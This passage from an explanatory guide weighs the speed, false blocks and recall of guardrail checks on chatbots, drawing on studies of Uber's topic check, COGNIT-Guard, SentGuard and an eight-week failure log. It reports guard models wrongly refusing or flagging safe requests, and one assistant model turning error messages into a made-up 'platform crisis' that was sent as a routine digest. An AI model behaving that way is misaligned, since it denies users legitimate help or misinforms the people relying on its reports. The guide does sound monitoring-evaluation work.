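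Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to its topic check to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this consistently because of network and serving delays, so Pal and colleagues compared open models on Uber's own servers:

| Model | Median delay | Good messages approved | Off-topic messages approved | Hostile messages approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
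| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |

Uber chose the last model, which let through the most hostile messages but blocked the fewest good ones and met the time limit. The model outputs a single token, and the server can reuse most of the computation because about 93% of the input is the same every time. In a load test of the finished design, the median call took between 19 and 25 milliseconds, excluding network delay. Each exchange needs two calls, one for the message and one for the reply.

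A pizzeria probably doesn't need that speed. Its customers already wait a second or more for the model to write, so they would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second. A judge that takes two seconds would add a noticeable delay.

### COGNIT-Guard's delays and wrong blocks

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured a two-step check on users' messages. A statistical classifier on an ordinary processor settles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a small language model on a specialised chip. The test messages are in Chinese, and many contain alarming words but are legitimate legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime.

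Before it was trained on such questions, the language model wrongly blocked 85 of 238 harmless ones. After training, it wrongly blocked one (0.4%) and missed 6 of 369 violations. Because the sample is small, the true rate of wrong blocks after training could be as high as 2.3%.

The model did much worse on a general Chinese safety test, where it wrongly flagged 27.0% of 1,406 safe questions. Mixing general examples into its training lowered this to 19.8%. A company that bought the check because of the 0.4% figure could therefore see about one in five safe questions blocked if its customers asked about other subjects.

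| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the ordinary processor | 38.9 ms |
| Transfer to the specialised chip | 28.8 ms |
| Language model on the chip | 21.8 ms |
| Complete system in live use | 41.6 ms |

In the live test, the classifier settled 123 of 130 messages and passed the other 7 on. The average delay was 38.9 + (7/130) × (28.8 + 21.8) ≈ 41.6 milliseconds.

By these figures, the supposedly fast first step takes longer than running the model it is meant to avoid. Sending every message straight to the model would take only 21.8 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the transfer. If every message needed the same transfer, going straight to the model would take about 50.6 milliseconds, slightly longer than the two-step system. An earlier simulation with stored inputs had predicted an average of only 14.3 milliseconds, so a developer should time the whole process in live use.

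To decide when to pass a message on, Chen chose the threshold that minimised errors, with an extra penalty for wrong blocks, while keeping the average delay within a limit. The live system wrongly blocked none of 48 harmless messages. This is encouraging, but the true rate of wrong blocks could still be about 6%.

### Replies shown word by word

When customers can read a reply as the model writes it, the timing of a check matters as well as its accuracy. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore scores late detections separately from timely ones.

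*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until a guard model has checked it along with everything before it. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so the customer mostly waits for the first sentence and its check. If a check takes 40 milliseconds, stopping to check each of ten sentences would add 400 milliseconds, while this method could add about 40.

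Their guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. Repeated checks make it more likely that a safe reply will be stopped, because one wrong flag is enough. If errors were independent, a guard with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sentence would stop about 18% of safe 20-sentence replies. On the researchers' own test set, which includes models' written reasoning, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59.4% of safe texts, compared with 10–15% on the other four sets.

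Checking a reply one sentence at a time works better for catching abuse than for catching false promises. "Large pizzas are 20% off" is a false offer on its own, but the next sentence may be "This applies only on Tuesdays". A shop should hold back replies about prices or allergies until the model has finished them.

### Eight weeks of failures in one system

The experiments above test checks against failures chosen in advance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead records failures that occurred in a personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks on its rules and configuration. Over eight weeks up to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

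A logging mistake once fed error messages to a language model instead of the notes it was meant to summarise. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu then examined the first 15 incidents. The existing tests and checks had prevented none of them, though they gave partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to test for anything like it. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for this reading.

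These percentages are weak evidence about other systems because they come from one system with one unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant built the system and also classified its incidents, and the 87% is their judgement of what the new checks would stop. The zero is partly a result of how the incidents were selected, since a problem that the tests caught never became a silent incident. Many of the checks tested software and configuration, not replies to customers. Wu expects the causes of failure to recur in other systems but doesn't claim that they will occur at the same frequencies.

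Whatever the percentages, a check can itself fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and passed every time. They were discovered when someone deliberately broke a rule and the new check for it did not fire. A pizzeria can test its checks the same way, by putting a wrong price in a test reply and confirming that the system stops it.

### Measuring the checks in use

Measuring a check's error rate requires labelled examples, because the share of replies it flags could double if either the bot became worse or the check became stricter. At Uber, a stronger model judges a sample of real messages without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. People then settle the disagreements and review some of the agreements, in case both models were wrong.

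The shop also needs to read replies that the checks passed. Say its bot writes 10,000 replies, the checks flag 300, and staff find that 120 of those are bad. They then read 500 random replies from the 9,700 unflagged ones and find two more bad ones. At that rate, the checks missed about 39 bad replies, so they caught 120 of about 159, a recall of about 75%.

That estimate is very uncertain. Two failures in 500 are compatible with about 5 to 140 missed replies, so the recall could be between 46% and 96%. Reading more replies narrows the range. Staff could also read a larger share of the replies that scored just below the threshold, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

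An overall figure can hide the most serious failures. If the checks catch all 200 off-topic replies but miss all 10 false statements about allergies, their overall recall is 95%. For this reason, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, recommend reporting results by category and listing the worst cases. Their advice comes from validating systems for financial institutions, not from an experiment.

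They also recommend repeating tests of known failures after any change to the model, prompt, search or guardrails. A better model may refuse more often or cite its sources differently, which can stop a check from working as well as it did before. Uber tests each new version of its rules on clear cases, hostile messages and recent real traffic. It leaves out the examples that prompted the change, because a rule will do well on the messages it was written to fix.

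The tests should use the same inputs as the live system, including any retrieved passages the guard model receives. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to a guard model's input could change its verdict, though it tested only five guard models.

### Fixing the cause instead

Every check accepts that the chatbot will keep making the mistake. Better documents, search, instructions or models can prevent it, usually without blocking anyone. The table returns to the invented shop bot that writes 50 bad replies in every 1,000, with a check that catches 80% of them and wrongly blocks 10% of the good ones:

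| Change | Bad replies that reach customers | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Add the check | 10 | 95 |
| Improve the search, halving the failures | 25 | 0 |
| Do both | 5 | About 98 |

The check prevents 40 misses and blocks 95 good replies, so it is worth having only if a miss costs at least 2.4 times as much as a wrong block. After the search improves, the check prevents only 20 misses, and the ratio has to be about 4.9. If later repairs bring the failures down to 10 in 1,000, it has to be over 12. The shop should therefore reconsider its thresholds after each repair and sometimes remove a check.

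Payzun and colleagues suggest finding the right repair by replaying failed conversations with one part changed. If the bot answers correctly when a developer supplies the right passage by hand, the search was probably at fault. If it still answers wrongly, the developer should look at the prompt or the model. Repairs need the same tests as a new check because they can also cause damage. For example, one added sentence kept Llama-3.3 on topic but made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse many good requests.

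Wu added several guards after the invented crisis incident, but thought the most important fix was a small one that sent error messages to a separate channel, where the language model could no longer read them. Adding safeguards can also create new faults. A tool Wu built to keep the system's settings consistent caused three incidents, and Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

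Fixing a failure usually makes it rarer but doesn't rule it out. A fix like that may be enough for off-topic chat, but not for refunds. Even if a better prompt made unauthorised refunds very rare, the shop should keep its $50 limit, because the limit takes almost no time to apply and a single large mistake could be expensive.
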